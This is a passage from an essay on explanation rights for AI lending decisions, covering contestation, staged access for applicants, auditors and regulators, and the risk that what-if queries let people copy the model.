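| Better prospects | Applicant | Changes within the person's reach | How many people who make the change then get the loan? |
| Supervision | Staff, auditors, regulators | The model, or unlimited queries | How many planted faults do they find? |

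This fits the evidence best, because methods that do well on one of these tasks can fail at another. It would also settle disputes that vague wording leaves open. For example, if an applicant asked for grounds to contest a refusal, a lender could no longer respond with advice on saving more.

The drawbacks are complexity and rigidity. A small lender would have to prepare several kinds of material, and companies may meet a fixed test while neglecting its purpose. The duty to help people improve their prospects could also conflict with accuracy. If a lender tells someone to clear their arrears and replaces the model six months later, it must either honour the old advice or let the person down. *Enabling contestation*, which concerns AI in courts, treats the right to an explanation as a design requirement that protects people's ability to contest decisions. Designing systems this way would reduce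 the expense, since it is easier to record the facts and reasons for each decision as the system makes it than to reconstruct them after a complaint.

### Who gets to see what

Much of the conflict with privacy and security comes from treating disclosure as all or nothing. The public can learn a system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its error rates for different groups without seeing the model itself. An applicant can see their own file and the reasons for the decision. Auditors can query the model freely under a duty of confidentiality, and regulators can inspect the whole model. The law already provides for some of this. Górski notes that Article 74(13) of the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment lets an authority or court see protected information before deciding what the applicant may have.

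What-if queries are the hardest case, because they help both applicants and people trying to copy the model. Three queries would reveal the rest of the two-feature loan model. Copying a linear model with 20 features takes 21 queries, so one applicant with five queries could not do it, but five applicants who pooled theirs could. A lender can make copying harder by returning only decisions and by allowing changes only to facts that the applicant disputes. But the second limit would stop Kenji from asking about race, so questions about forbidden factors would need an exception, or an auditor who could ask them on the applicant's behalf.

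Staged access does not help when the lender wants to keep the reason for the refusal secret. Suppose a lender refuses an honest applicant because a fraud check flagged a pattern that fraudsters could easily avoid. Telling the applicant about the pattern would weaken the check, but the applicant cannot contest the refusal if only the regulator is told. An independent reviewer who knows the pattern could question the applicant without revealing it, but the applicant would have to trust that the reviewer had asked the right questions.
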